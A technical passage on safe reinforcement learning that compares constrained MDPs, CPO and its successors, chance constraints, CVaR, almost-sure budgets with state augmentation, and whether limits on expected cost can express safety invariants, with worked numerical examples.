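Real learners change their policies more gradually, but the weakness remains. Chow and colleagues note that the joint search for a policy and a Lagrange multiplier can be numerically unstable, and that the method makes a policy safe only in the long run, with little assurance about the policies used during training. That lack of assurance matters when training on a physical robot, though it may not in a simulator.

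Chow and colleagues' alternative gives each state its own budget. They call a function B on states a Lyapunov function if it is at most d at the start, zero at the end, and satisfies a one-step condition under a known safe policy. In every state, the expected cost of the next step plus the expected budget of the next state must be at most the current state's budget. Any other policy that satisfies this condition in every state also meets the limit for the whole run. In the ledge example, B can be 0.005 at Start, 1 on Ice and 0 at Goal. The condition at Start is then 0.02q × 1 ≤ 0.005, which again gives q ≤ 0.25. As with an inductive invariant, checking single steps proves something about whole runs, but here the conclusion concerns an average. Good budgets are hard to find, and Chow and colleagues can guarantee that theirs permit an optimal policy only if the known safe policy is already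 close to one.

### Deriving constrained policy optimisation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) also aimed to keep policies within the limit during training, but with neural networks and without a model of the environment. Their algorithm, CPO, improves a policy in small steps and predicts how each step will change the expected cost before taking it.

The prediction uses the advantage A(s, a). This is the difference between the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and follows its old policy π afterwards, and the total it expects if it follows π all along. The cost advantage A_C is the same thing for costs. A known identity relates the advantage to the effect of switching to a new policy π′:

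J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)], with states s from π′ and actions a from π′.

The states follow the discounted state distribution of π′, which the agent has not run yet. CPO instead uses the many states the agent has already collected with π, and the result is called a surrogate.

The surrogate is accurate for small changes to the policy. Suppose an agent enters a room with probability 0.1 and, once inside, presses a harmful button with probability 0.1. Its expected cost, ignoring discounting, is 0.01. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, the true cost becomes 0.04, but the surrogate predicts 0.03. The surrogate calculates the effect of each change with the other probability at its old value, then adds the two effects. This leaves out the extra cost of pressing the button more often in a room the agent also enters more often.

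Achiam and colleagues bound this error. If π′ differs from π in its choice of actions, its later states differ too, but the two distributions over states can only drift apart by an amount proportional to the average difference in action probabilities. This gives

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] + 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[D(s)],

where the states now come from π and the actions from π′. D(s) is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in s. The number ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage under π′. For rewards there is a matching lower bound.

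One could choose each new policy so that this upper bound stays at or below d. If the first policy were feasible, every later policy would be too, and the reward would never fall. But the steps would be very small. If γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and the current policy's expected cost is one unit below the limit, a step that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged could have an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most five billionths. KL divergence is another measure of how much two distributions differ. The trust-region methods on which CPO is based typically allow 0.01.

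CPO therefore drops the error term from the constraint and limits the size of the step separately. Each update looks for the π′ that

- maximises E[A(s, a)], the surrogate for reward,
- keeps the surrogate cost, J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], at or below d, and
- keeps the average KL divergence from π at or below δ.

The policies within δ form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, an agent that chooses between two actions can raise the probability of one from 25 to about 31 per cent, if it makes the same change in every state.

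For a network with thousands of parameters, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO approximates the reward and the cost by linear functions of the parameters, and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. The trust region then becomes an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit becomes a flat boundary. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the permitted side, the limit has no effect on the step. If the boundary cuts the ellipsoid, CPO finds the best permitted point inside it. To do this, it computes a new multiplier instead of carrying one over from the last round.

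Sometimes the whole trust region lies on the forbidden side of the cost constraint, because an earlier step left the policy too far over the limit to return in one step. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step that reduces the cost as much as the trust region permits.

Both kinds of step rely on approximations, so the algorithm then runs a backtracking line search. It tries the full step, estimates the surrogate cost from the sampled runs, and shortens the step until the estimate satisfies the constraint.

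### A worst-case bound larger than the worst case

Dropping the error term has a price, which Achiam and colleagues state. The average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2) inside the trust region, so a policy that solves the update exactly satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the theorem allows about fourteen times the maximum possible cost. At γ = 0.995, the value used in the experiments, the second term is about 5,600 and the maximum possible cost is 200.

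A value of ε = 1 is not extreme either, since with these costs one action can change the expected future cost by up to 100. At γ = 0.99, ε would have to be about 0.0007 to bring the slack down to 1. A small change of policy in every state makes ε small, but the trust region limits only the average change, so a large change in a rarely visited state can keep ε large. The bound also leaves out sampling error. Achiam and colleagues' abstract refers to "near-constraint satisfaction", which fairly describes their results, but the theorem does not guarantee it with ordinary settings.

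Sampling error matters most when the harm is rare. CPO's largest robot trained on batches of 50,000 steps with 1,000 steps per run, or about 50 runs per update. In 50 runs of the ledge example, an agent that always takes the Ledge has a 36 per cent chance of never falling. The algorithm would then estimate a cost of zero for a policy whose expected cost is four times the limit.

### Running in circles and collecting apples

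Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running along a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip much narrower than the circle. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps the agent inside the strip. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid with 102 state variables.

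| Task | Steps per run | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 |

To leave a margin for error, they added a term to the cost in every task except Point-Gather. A small network predicted the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The added term penalised the agent for that risk, giving it a warning signal before the first actual violation.

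CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks. An unconstrained algorithm exceeded the limit in every task, which confirms that the limits conflicted with the reward. A Lagrangian method with the same trust-region steps usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle, its policy seemed safe until about the 350th iteration, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting with a high multiplier of 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

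Fixed penalties did even worse. In Ant-Circle, an ant trained with a penalty of 1 collected reward but incurred enormous costs, while one trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. In the ledge example, behaviour changes just as abruptly at a penalty of 200.

These results are averages over five or ten training runs per task, and most of the plotted costs include predicted risk as well as actual violations. They show that CPO can keep average cost near a chosen value, as its designers intended, but not that violations are rare. An agent exactly at the limit in Point-Gather still hits about one bomb every ten episodes. Researchers have since tested CPO on larger benchmarks.

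### Successors to CPO

In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues split each policy update into two steps. The agent first takes the best step for reward, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearised cost limit. Because of the second step, a policy that exceeds the limit needs no special recovery rule. The worst-case bound is the same as CPO's for policies that start within the limit, and grows with the size of the violation for those that don't. On two robot tasks like those used to test CPO and two traffic-control tasks, they report on average about 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods.

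*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) keeps CPO's trust region but limits the probability that a run costs more than ℓ, instead of the expected cost. This probability must not exceed a tolerated probability ε, such as 0.02. One could express the same limit in CPO by giving each run over ℓ a cost of 1 and every other run a cost of 0, but at a rate of 2 per cent, only two runs in a hundred would provide any signal.

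Their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost instead, to which every run contributes. Cantelli's inequality guarantees the required probability for any distribution of costs if

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² and μ ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 0.02, the factor 1/ε − 1 is 49, so the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. Canary adds the running cost to the state so that it can estimate the variance step by step. If no feasible policy lies within the trust region, it recovers by first bringing the mean below ℓ and then reducing the variance.

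Tangri and Calliess compared it with CPO, using the 0-or-1 cost just described, and with PPO, a common algorithm that ignores costs. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run fast on a limited battery. In PointGoal, the agent must reach a target without crossing hazards, and in IcyLake it must cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The figures are averages over the second half of 30 training runs per method.

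| Task | Method | Episodes over the cost limit | Training runs within the 2% target | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
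| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the more reliable of the two constrained methods but much too cautious on EcoAnt, where it used a tenth of the permitted risk and earned 40 per cent of CPO's reward. Canary's theoretical bound contains CPO's factor √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², with the discount factor for costs in place of γ. Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs in their experiments, which makes that factor infinite. Nine years after CPO, the evidence that such methods stay within their limits still comes from experiments.

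### The case for expected-cost limits

A budget is the right kind of limit for many harms. A gearbox wears a little with every start, a battery drains with every movement, and a network delays some packets whenever traffic is heavy. No single start or delayed packet is a violation, so there is no natural invariant on the present state, and the owner cares about the total. Chow and colleagues argue that in applications such as robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance, it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over particular states and actions. For wear across a large fleet, even the average is the right quantity, since the owner pays for all the repairs and an early failure in one machine offsets a late one in another, but this argument is much weaker for falls into Pit.

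Some risk is also unavoidable. If the Road fails once in a million runs, no policy satisfies the invariant, but the CMDP's solution barely changes. With d = 0.005, the agent now takes the Ledge with probability 0.24996 instead of 0.25. A designer who wants more safety can lower the limit as far as one in a million, and solving the linear program shows exactly how much reward the agent loses with each reduction.

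Supporters also value the explicit trade-off. Everyone who builds a car or approves a drug accepts some harm, and regulators and the public can dispute a written limit of 5,000 falls per million runs. A penalty in a reward function makes the same trade-off less visibly, and designers have to reset it whenever the rewards change. Under the CMDP, the agent still takes the Ledge a quarter of the time if someone raises its reward from 10 to 1,000. Only the multiplier changes, from 200 to 49,700, which shows the designer how much more reward the agent could gain from a looser limit. An invariant also stays the same when the reward changes, but it has no corresponding multiplier.

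Finally, constrained MDPs are tractable when the model is known. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions gives a linear program with 10,000 variables, which ordinary software can easily solve, and each further cost limit adds one constraint. The solution is optimal over all policies, including those with unlimited memory. When a neural network has to learn from samples instead, CPO and its successors keep the same form of problem but don't guarantee, as the linear program does, that the solution is within the limit.

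## Limits on the cost of each trajectory and on the probability of violation

A delivery drone has enough charge for 20 minutes in the air. If the limit applies only to the average time a flight needs, half the flights could need 30 minutes and end in a crash. If the drone must never run out of charge, there may be no acceptable policy that takes off, because there is always a tiny chance that strong wind will keep the drone up too long.

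Between these two positions, a designer can constrain the distribution of outcomes over trajectories by limiting how often runs go wrong, how bad the worst runs are, or the total cost of each run.

### How small risks add up

For an unsafe set and runs of T steps, a chance constraint with tolerated probability δ is

P(sₜ is unsafe for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ.

Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint, because it covers all the steps together.

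A limit on the risk of each separate step is much weaker. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation at every step, independently of the past. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. To keep the risk of the whole run at 1 per cent, the risk per step must be about one in a million.

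The simplest way to enforce a chance constraint is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each step, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues call this limit a conservative approximation, because every policy that meets it also meets the chance constraint, but not the other way round. With δ = 0.02, for example, a policy that spends 50 steps in the unsafe set in one run out of a hundred meets the chance constraint, since its probability of violation is 0.01, but exceeds the new limit, since its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.

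An exact method counts only the first violation. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a flag to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far, and assigns a cost of 1 only at the first unsafe step. Each run then costs either 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. The chance-constrained problem therefore becomes an ordinary CMDP on a larger state space. In the ledge example, the agent can enter Pit only once, so a chance constraint with δ = 0.005 has the same solution as a cost limit of 0.005, including the coin toss.

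A learner without a model has to estimate the probability of violation from sampled trajectories. The method in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) tests each candidate policy on fresh trajectories. It accepts the policy only if the upper confidence bound on the probability of violation is within the limit, and otherwise reports the case as unresolved. Small limits require many trajectories. Even with no violations, it takes about 3,000 to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

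### Stochastic invariants

Chance constraints have a counterpart in program proofs. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić, 2016) defines a stochastic invariant as a condition together with an upper bound p on the probability of violating it. For an agent, this is a set of states that it leaves with probability at most p. If the Road fails once in a million runs, the safe set is not an invariant under "always Road", but it is a stochastic invariant with p = 10⁻⁶. Under "always Ledge", p is 0.02.

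In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a program starts with x = 10 and repeats a loop while x is at least 0. When x is at most 100, each pass adds a random number between −2 and 1, so x tends to fall and the program soon stops. When x is above 100, each pass adds a random number between −1 and 2, so x tends to climb and the program probably never stops. "x ≤ 100" is not an invariant, because x can climb past 100, but they put the probability that x ever exceeds 100 below 10⁻⁵.

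One way to prove such a bound is to find a function whose expected value never rises. Take

M(x) = e^{1.54(x − 100)}.

While x is at most 100, a pass through the loop does not raise the expected value of M. M is at least 1 once x reaches 100, so if x gets there with probability p, the expected value of M is at least p. M starts at e^{−138.6}, or about 10⁻⁶⁰, and its expected value cannot rise, so p is at most 10⁻⁶⁰. A process of this kind is a supermartingale. Chatterjee and colleagues use a related kind, which decreases on average outside the set that the program should avoid. A computer can search efficiently for linear supermartingales of this related kind.

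A stochastic invariant does not help with a robot that runs forever under normally distributed noise. The robot almost surely leaves any bounded region eventually, so the bound p on the probability of leaving cannot be below 1. The designer then has to fix the length of the run, and the bound gets worse as runs get longer.

### Policies that give up

A chance constraint allows some runs to be unsafe and does not restrict what the agent does in them. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy may then fail on purpose. In its example, an agent can give up, which costs nothing but is certain to be unsafe, or try, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25 per cent, the lowest-cost policy tries in only half of the runs. Always trying would double both the success rate and the average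 cost.

Schmid and colleagues count only the costs of safe runs, because an airline, for example, would not treat the fuel a crashed aircraft did not burn as a saving. Their method gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, and the weighted share of safe runs must reach the required probability. In the example, always trying is then optimal, but trying half the time is equally good. The change removes the incentive to fail but adds no incentive to be safer than required.

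They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost of the successful ones was 21.8 under the standard method and 19.7 under theirs, but failed runs may have a high cost under their method. These costs matter when a violation is reversible. If a building is at 26 °C instead of 23 °C for an afternoon, the owner still pays the electricity bill, and may accept some discomfort to lower it.

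### The cost of the worst runs

A chance constraint also does not depend on how large a violation is. Suppose two policies exceed a cost limit of 5 in 2 per cent of runs and have zero cost in the rest. In the runs that exceed the limit, the first policy has a cost of 6 and the second has a cost of 600. Both policies have the same probability of violation.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them, because it is the average cost of a chosen share of the worst runs. For the worst 2 per cent, it is 6 under one policy and 600 under the other. If the worst share is 1 − α, the formula is

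CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The best ν is the value at risk, a cost that separates the worst runs from the rest. When α = 0, CVaR is the average cost over all runs, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the worst possible cost. A designer can therefore move gradually from a CMDP to an almost-sure limit by raising α.

A limit on CVaR implies a chance constraint. If the worst 2 per cent of runs cost at most d on average, no more than 2 per cent of runs can exceed d, because otherwise all of the worst 2 per cent would exceed d, and so would their average. But CVaR is still an average, so a limit of 10 on the worst 2 per cent allows one run in 10,000 to cost 2,000 if the others cost nothing.

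Papers differ in how they use the name "CVaR" and the symbol α. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, use "CVaR" for a limit on the expected excess, E[max(C − d, 0)], which averages over all runs. With d = 5, the expected excess is 0.02 and 11.9 for the two policies above. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the formula above but report using α = 0.01 to approximate an almost-sure limit. In that formula, α = 0.01 would average the worst 99 per cent of runs.

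### A budget for every run

The drone needs an almost-sure budget, P(C ≤ d) = 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares such a budget with a limit on expected cost. In the paper's example, the agent has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the run.

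Suppose first that the expected damage may be at most 5. If the agent goes left with probability q each time, it goes left q/(1 − q) times on average, which equals 5 when q = 5/6. The damage exceeds 5 units if the agent goes left at least six times, which has probability

(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33.

About a third of runs cause more than 5 units of damage, about 2 per cent cause more than 20, and one in six causes none.

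If the damage must almost surely stay within 5 units, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. Every run then has a damage of 5 and a reward of 5, the same as the random policy's average reward. The stricter limit doesn't reduce the average reward here, but it does require memory. A stationary policy goes left with the same probability every time, so unless that probability is zero, it might go left six times. The only stationary policy that meets the limit therefore always goes right and gets no reward.

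The policy that counts to five is also optimal under the limit on expected damage, but an algorithm that searches only stationary policies, as CMDP theory permits, cannot find it.

In a second version of the example, going left causes damage with probability 0.6, so the agent has to count the damage it has taken rather than its actions. The best policy within the budget goes left until it has taken five units of damage, which earns 8.3 on average and never less than 5. The random policy that meets the limit on expected damage earns the same average, but a third of its runs exceed five units of damage.

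### Turning the budget into an invariant

State augmentation gives the policy a record of past damage by adding the remaining damage budget, K, to the state. K starts at d = 5 and falls by one with each unit of damage, so the limit "at most five units per run" becomes the invariant K ≥ 0. Once K reaches 0, the agent must avoid all further damage.

The fixed-point algorithm for controlled invariant sets would work on the pairs (s, K), but Castellano and colleagues use a more compact method. They compute the minimal budget k*(s, a), the smallest budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within it:

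k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of { damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) }.

The maximum accounts for the worst transition, and the minimum lets the agent choose its best next action. The agent may take an action whenever its budget K is at least k*. In the example, going left requires a budget of 1 and going right a budget of 0. In the ledge example, the Ledge requires 1 and the Road 0, so an agent with a budget of 0 can take only the Road. Adding the same number to every k* gives another solution of the equation, so the algorithm starts from zero and increases to the smallest solution. Learning k* takes relatively few samples because it depends only on which transitions are possible.

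The set of acceptable states now depends on the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a separate safe set for each remaining budget. For example, if every route out of a room causes two units of damage, the room is in the safe set for a budget of 2 but not for a budget of 1.

With a budget of 5, augmentation turns each state into six. If costs can be any real number, K has infinitely many possible values. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that McMahan and Zhu proved hardness results for budgets that must hold at every step and also gave approximation algorithms.

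### Training on the remaining budget

Sauté RL applies this augmentation to neural networks ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented"). It adds the remaining budget z to the state and updates it by

z′ = (z − cost) / γ, with z = d at the start,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by γ is necessary because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. In the experiments γ is 1, and z is simply the budget left.

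The agent receives its ordinary task signal while z is non-negative, and instead receives a fixed penalty n at each step once z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget almost surely. A learning algorithm can't use an infinite penalty, so they set n to a finite value, such as 200. They also prove that as n grows, the optimal value approaches the optimal value under an infinite penalty.

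A finite penalty puts a price on violations again. A result by Jiang and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They also add the accumulated cost to the state, but charge λ for each unit by which a run exceeds the limit. Let R be the best expected reward without any limit, and R₀ the best reward if every run must stay within the limit. Under the best policy for a given λ, the expected excess is at most

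(R − R₀) / λ.

This holds because the agent could earn R₀ without any penalty, so it accepts penalties only if the extra reward is at least as large. In the ledge example with d = 0, R is 10 and R₀ is 6. A penalty of 200 guarantees only that the expected excess is at most 0.02, which still allows the agent to take the Ledge every time. The bound approaches zero as λ grows.

In practice, larger penalties help only up to a point. Sootla and colleagues varied the penalty n on a task where the agent has to balance a double pendulum. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over the budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute this rise to numerical problems.

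Sauté RL changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so it works with many existing algorithms. Sootla and colleagues tested it with several of them on a pendulum swing-up task, training each method five times and, for most methods, testing each trained policy 100 times. Sauté versions of three standard algorithms never exceeded the budget in these tests, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes did. Even after 500 test runs without a violation, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent, so the test does not establish what the paper calls safety "with probability 1". In a harder navigation task, a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

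Experiments on the double pendulum show why the policy needs its budget as an input. Without z in the state, the agent left much of the budget unused and performed worse. Including z also lets one policy work with several budgets. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

### Seven formulations, and whether they reduce to two

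Wachi and colleagues collect seven common ways to write a safety constraint. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, and sums run over the whole trajectory.

| Formulation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d |
| Expected visits to the unsafe set | E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ is unsafe)] ≤ d |
| Joint chance constraint | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ δ |
| Expected cost of each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
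| Almost-sure total cost | P(Σ γᵗ cₜ ≤ d) = 1 |
| Almost-sure cost of each step, constant threshold | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t |
| Almost-sure cost of each step, varying threshold | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |

A limit on visits to the unsafe set is a limit on expected total cost in which each unsafe step costs 1, and a constant threshold is a special case of a varying one. Wachi and colleagues also claim that limits on total cost can be rewritten as thresholds for each step. The two formulations with thresholds dₜ would then cover all the others except the chance constraint, which they only approximate.

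As long as costs are not negative, a run's total cost stays within d exactly when the cost of each step is at most the budget left before that step. However, a designer cannot write down the remaining budget in advance as a threshold.

Suppose a run has two steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and the total cost may be at most 1. One policy has a cost of 1 only at the first step, and another only at the second. Both are within the limit, so fixed thresholds on the cost of each step must be at least 1 to allow both policies. But these thresholds also allow a policy with a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2. No fixed thresholds therefore allow exactly the policies that satisfy the limit, whether it applies to the expected total or to every run.

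The proofs avoid this problem by letting the thresholds vary. For the almost-sure limit, the threshold at each step is the budget left in that run, which depends on the run's history. For the expected limit, the threshold is the average budget left, which depends on the policy.

State augmentation makes the reduction work for almost-sure limits. When the state includes the remaining budget z, the rule "cost ≤ z" is the same at every step, and an agent that knows the cost can check it before acting. This does not work for a limit on expected cost, because the average budget left depends on all the policy's other runs, and a single run does not contain that information.

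Thresholds can still be useful as a stricter substitute for a budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a new threshold before each action from the budget, the number of steps left, and other information about the situation. How strict the thresholds are depends on how the method spreads the budget. If it divided 5 units equally over 100 steps, the first threshold would be 0.05, and Castellano's agent could not go left even once.

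### Limiting the highest cost in a run

An agent may also need to limit the highest cost at any single step of a run instead of the total. When a robot arm presses on an object, for example, one large force can do more harm than many small ones. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCPO, an algorithm that adapts CPO to limit the expected maximum cost.

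CPO needs a cost that adds up over the steps, and a maximum does not. SCPO therefore adds the highest cost so far, M, to the state and charges only for increases in it:

D = max(cost − M, 0).

If the costs in a run are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the charges are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the run. SCPO can then limit the expected sum of the charges with the same kind of trust region, recovery step and line search as CPO.

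SCPO also keeps the error term that CPO drops, so an exact update would keep the expected maximum within its limit w. For a run of H steps, the term is 2(H + 1)ε√(δ/2), where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy. With H = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 142ε. If no step can cost more than 1, the expected maximum can't exceed 1, so ε has to be below about 0.007 for the limit to allow any update. Like CPO's implementation, SCPO's relies on samples and approximations.

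SCPO limits the average, over runs, of the highest cost in each run, not the cost of every state as the name "state-wise" suggests. If one run in a hundred has a maximum cost of 10 and the others have no cost, the expected maximum is 0.1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible after training. When every violation costs 1 and every other step costs 0, the highest cost is 1 in runs with a violation and 0 in the rest. The expected maximum is then the probability that a run contains a violation, so SCPO's limit is a chance constraint.

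For other costs, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the mean of the maximum cost plus k times its variance. If the variance is never less than ψ, the maximum cost stays below this sum with probability at least

1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1).

The designer can raise this probability by increasing k, but the k needed depends on ψ. With ψ = 0.01, k = 10 guarantees only 50 per cent, and guaranteeing 99 per cent requires a k of about 100. Canary, which Tangri and Calliess designed for total costs, sets its margin as a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the multiple depends only on the tolerated probability of violation.

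## Can a limit on expected cost express an invariant?

With the right costs, one kind of constraint can turn into another. For example, SCPO's limit on the expected maximum cost can become a chance constraint. Sun and colleagues claim that a CMDP can express an invariant in this way and is therefore the more general framework. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step that breaks the rule and 0 to every other step, then sets the limit on the total to zero. They are right about this, and the result also holds under weaker assumptions than theirs.

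### A limit of zero

Let pₜ be the probability that the agent is in the unsafe set at step t under a policy π. If each unsafe step costs 1, the expected total cost is

J_C(π) = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …

The claim is that J_C(π) ≤ 0 if and only if the agent almost surely never enters the unsafe set.

- Suppose J_C(π) ≤ 0. No term in the sum is negative, so every term must be zero. Since γᵗ is positive, every pₜ is zero. The probability of ever entering the unsafe set is at most p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + …, which is also zero.
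- Suppose the agent almost surely stays safe. Then every pₜ is zero, and so is J_C(π).

The proof works for any cost that is positive on every unsafe state and zero on every safe one, not just a cost of 1 on unsafe states, because the expected cost of step t is then positive exactly when pₜ is. Sun and colleagues assume runs of finite length and no discounting, but the proof requires neither assumption. It also holds for continuous states, because it does not rely on counting paths.

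However, costs must never be negative. Suppose a designer gives the agent a credit of 0.1 for reaching Goal. An agent that always takes the Ledge then has an expected cost of 0.02 − 0.098 = −0.078, which is below zero even though one run in fifty ends in Pit.

The equivalence is useful in proofs. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state and rewrite "almost surely no damage beyond the budget" as an expected total of zero. This makes their problem an ordinary CMDP, so they can apply the theorem that an optimal policy for a CMDP needs no memory. The agent therefore has to remember only its remaining budget. The same step works for the hospital robot's disinfection rule and any other rule that a monitor can track.

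Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a CMDP limits only the average expected cost over starting states, while a state-wise constraint must hold from each of them. This makes no difference at a limit of zero, because an average of non-negative costs is zero only if every starting state with positive probability has an expected cost of zero. At a positive limit, the average can meet the limit while some starting states exceed it. If half the runs start where the expected cost is 0 and half where it is 0.01, the average meets a limit of 0.005, but the expected cost for the second half is twice the limit.

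### What any positive limit allows

Now let d be positive but small, such as one in a million. In the ledge example, the agent can then take the Ledge with probability d/0.02, or once in 20,000 runs, and it will do so because the Ledge gives more reward.

The same construction works in general. Take a safe policy and an unsafe one with expected cost K > d. At the start of each run, the agent chooses the unsafe policy with probability d/K and the safe one otherwise. The expected cost is then d, and the agent enters the unsafe set with positive probability. If the unsafe policy earns more reward than the safe one, so does the mixture. No positive limit is therefore equivalent to the invariant, unless every policy is safe. Raising the cost of a violation does not help, since a cost of 1,000 with a limit of 0.005 is the same constraint as a cost of 1 with a limit of 0.000005.

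There is an exception if the agent may not randomise. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a smallest expected cost among the unsafe ones. Any limit below that cost rules out every unsafe policy. In the example the smallest cost is 0.02, so a limit of 0.01 would leave only the Road. But the designer has to know the smallest cost, which can depend on the rarest transition in the model, and the usual CMDP algorithms search over randomised policies.

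### Late harm at a discount

At a limit of zero, discounting is harmless, because a positive weight cannot hide a positive cost. At a positive limit it makes late violations cheap. Suppose that a violation costs 1 once and that all of a policy's risk falls at step t. The limit then allows a probability of up to d/γᵗ. For γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01:

| Step of the violation | Weight γᵗ | Largest probability allowed |
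|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 458 | 0.01002 | 99.8% |
| 459 | 0.00992 | 100% |

A policy that is certain to fail at step 459 meets the limit on expected cost. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that step comes about 46 seconds into the run. If the agent stays in the unsafe set and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, the total cost is a hundred times as large, but the limit still allows certain failure from step 917 onwards.

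The effect is small in the ledge example because the example is short. The fall incurs its cost at the agent's second action, so with γ = 0.9 it counts as 0.9. A limit of 0.005 then allows a chance of about 0.0056 of reaching Pit. If the designer instead assigns the cost to being in Pit, two steps after the start, the weight is 0.81 and the allowed chance is about 0.0062.

A designer could lower d to make up for the discount. To keep the chance of a violation within 1,000 steps below 1 per cent at γ = 0.99, d would have to be about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. That limit would be about 23,000 times too strict for a violation at the first step. It is simpler to discount the rewards but not the costs. Sun and colleagues note that the two discount factors can differ, though they use a single one to simplify their notation.

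### No slack at zero

A limit of exactly zero avoids these problems but creates others. The linear program still works in a small known model. With the limit I ≤ 0 in the ledge example, it returns L = 0, which is the Road. But solvers work with rounded numbers and typically accept constraint violations of around one in a million. If the chance of Ice were 10⁻⁹, the solver could return "always Ledge" and report that the constraint holds. The fixed-point algorithm avoids this problem because it checks only whether a transition is possible.

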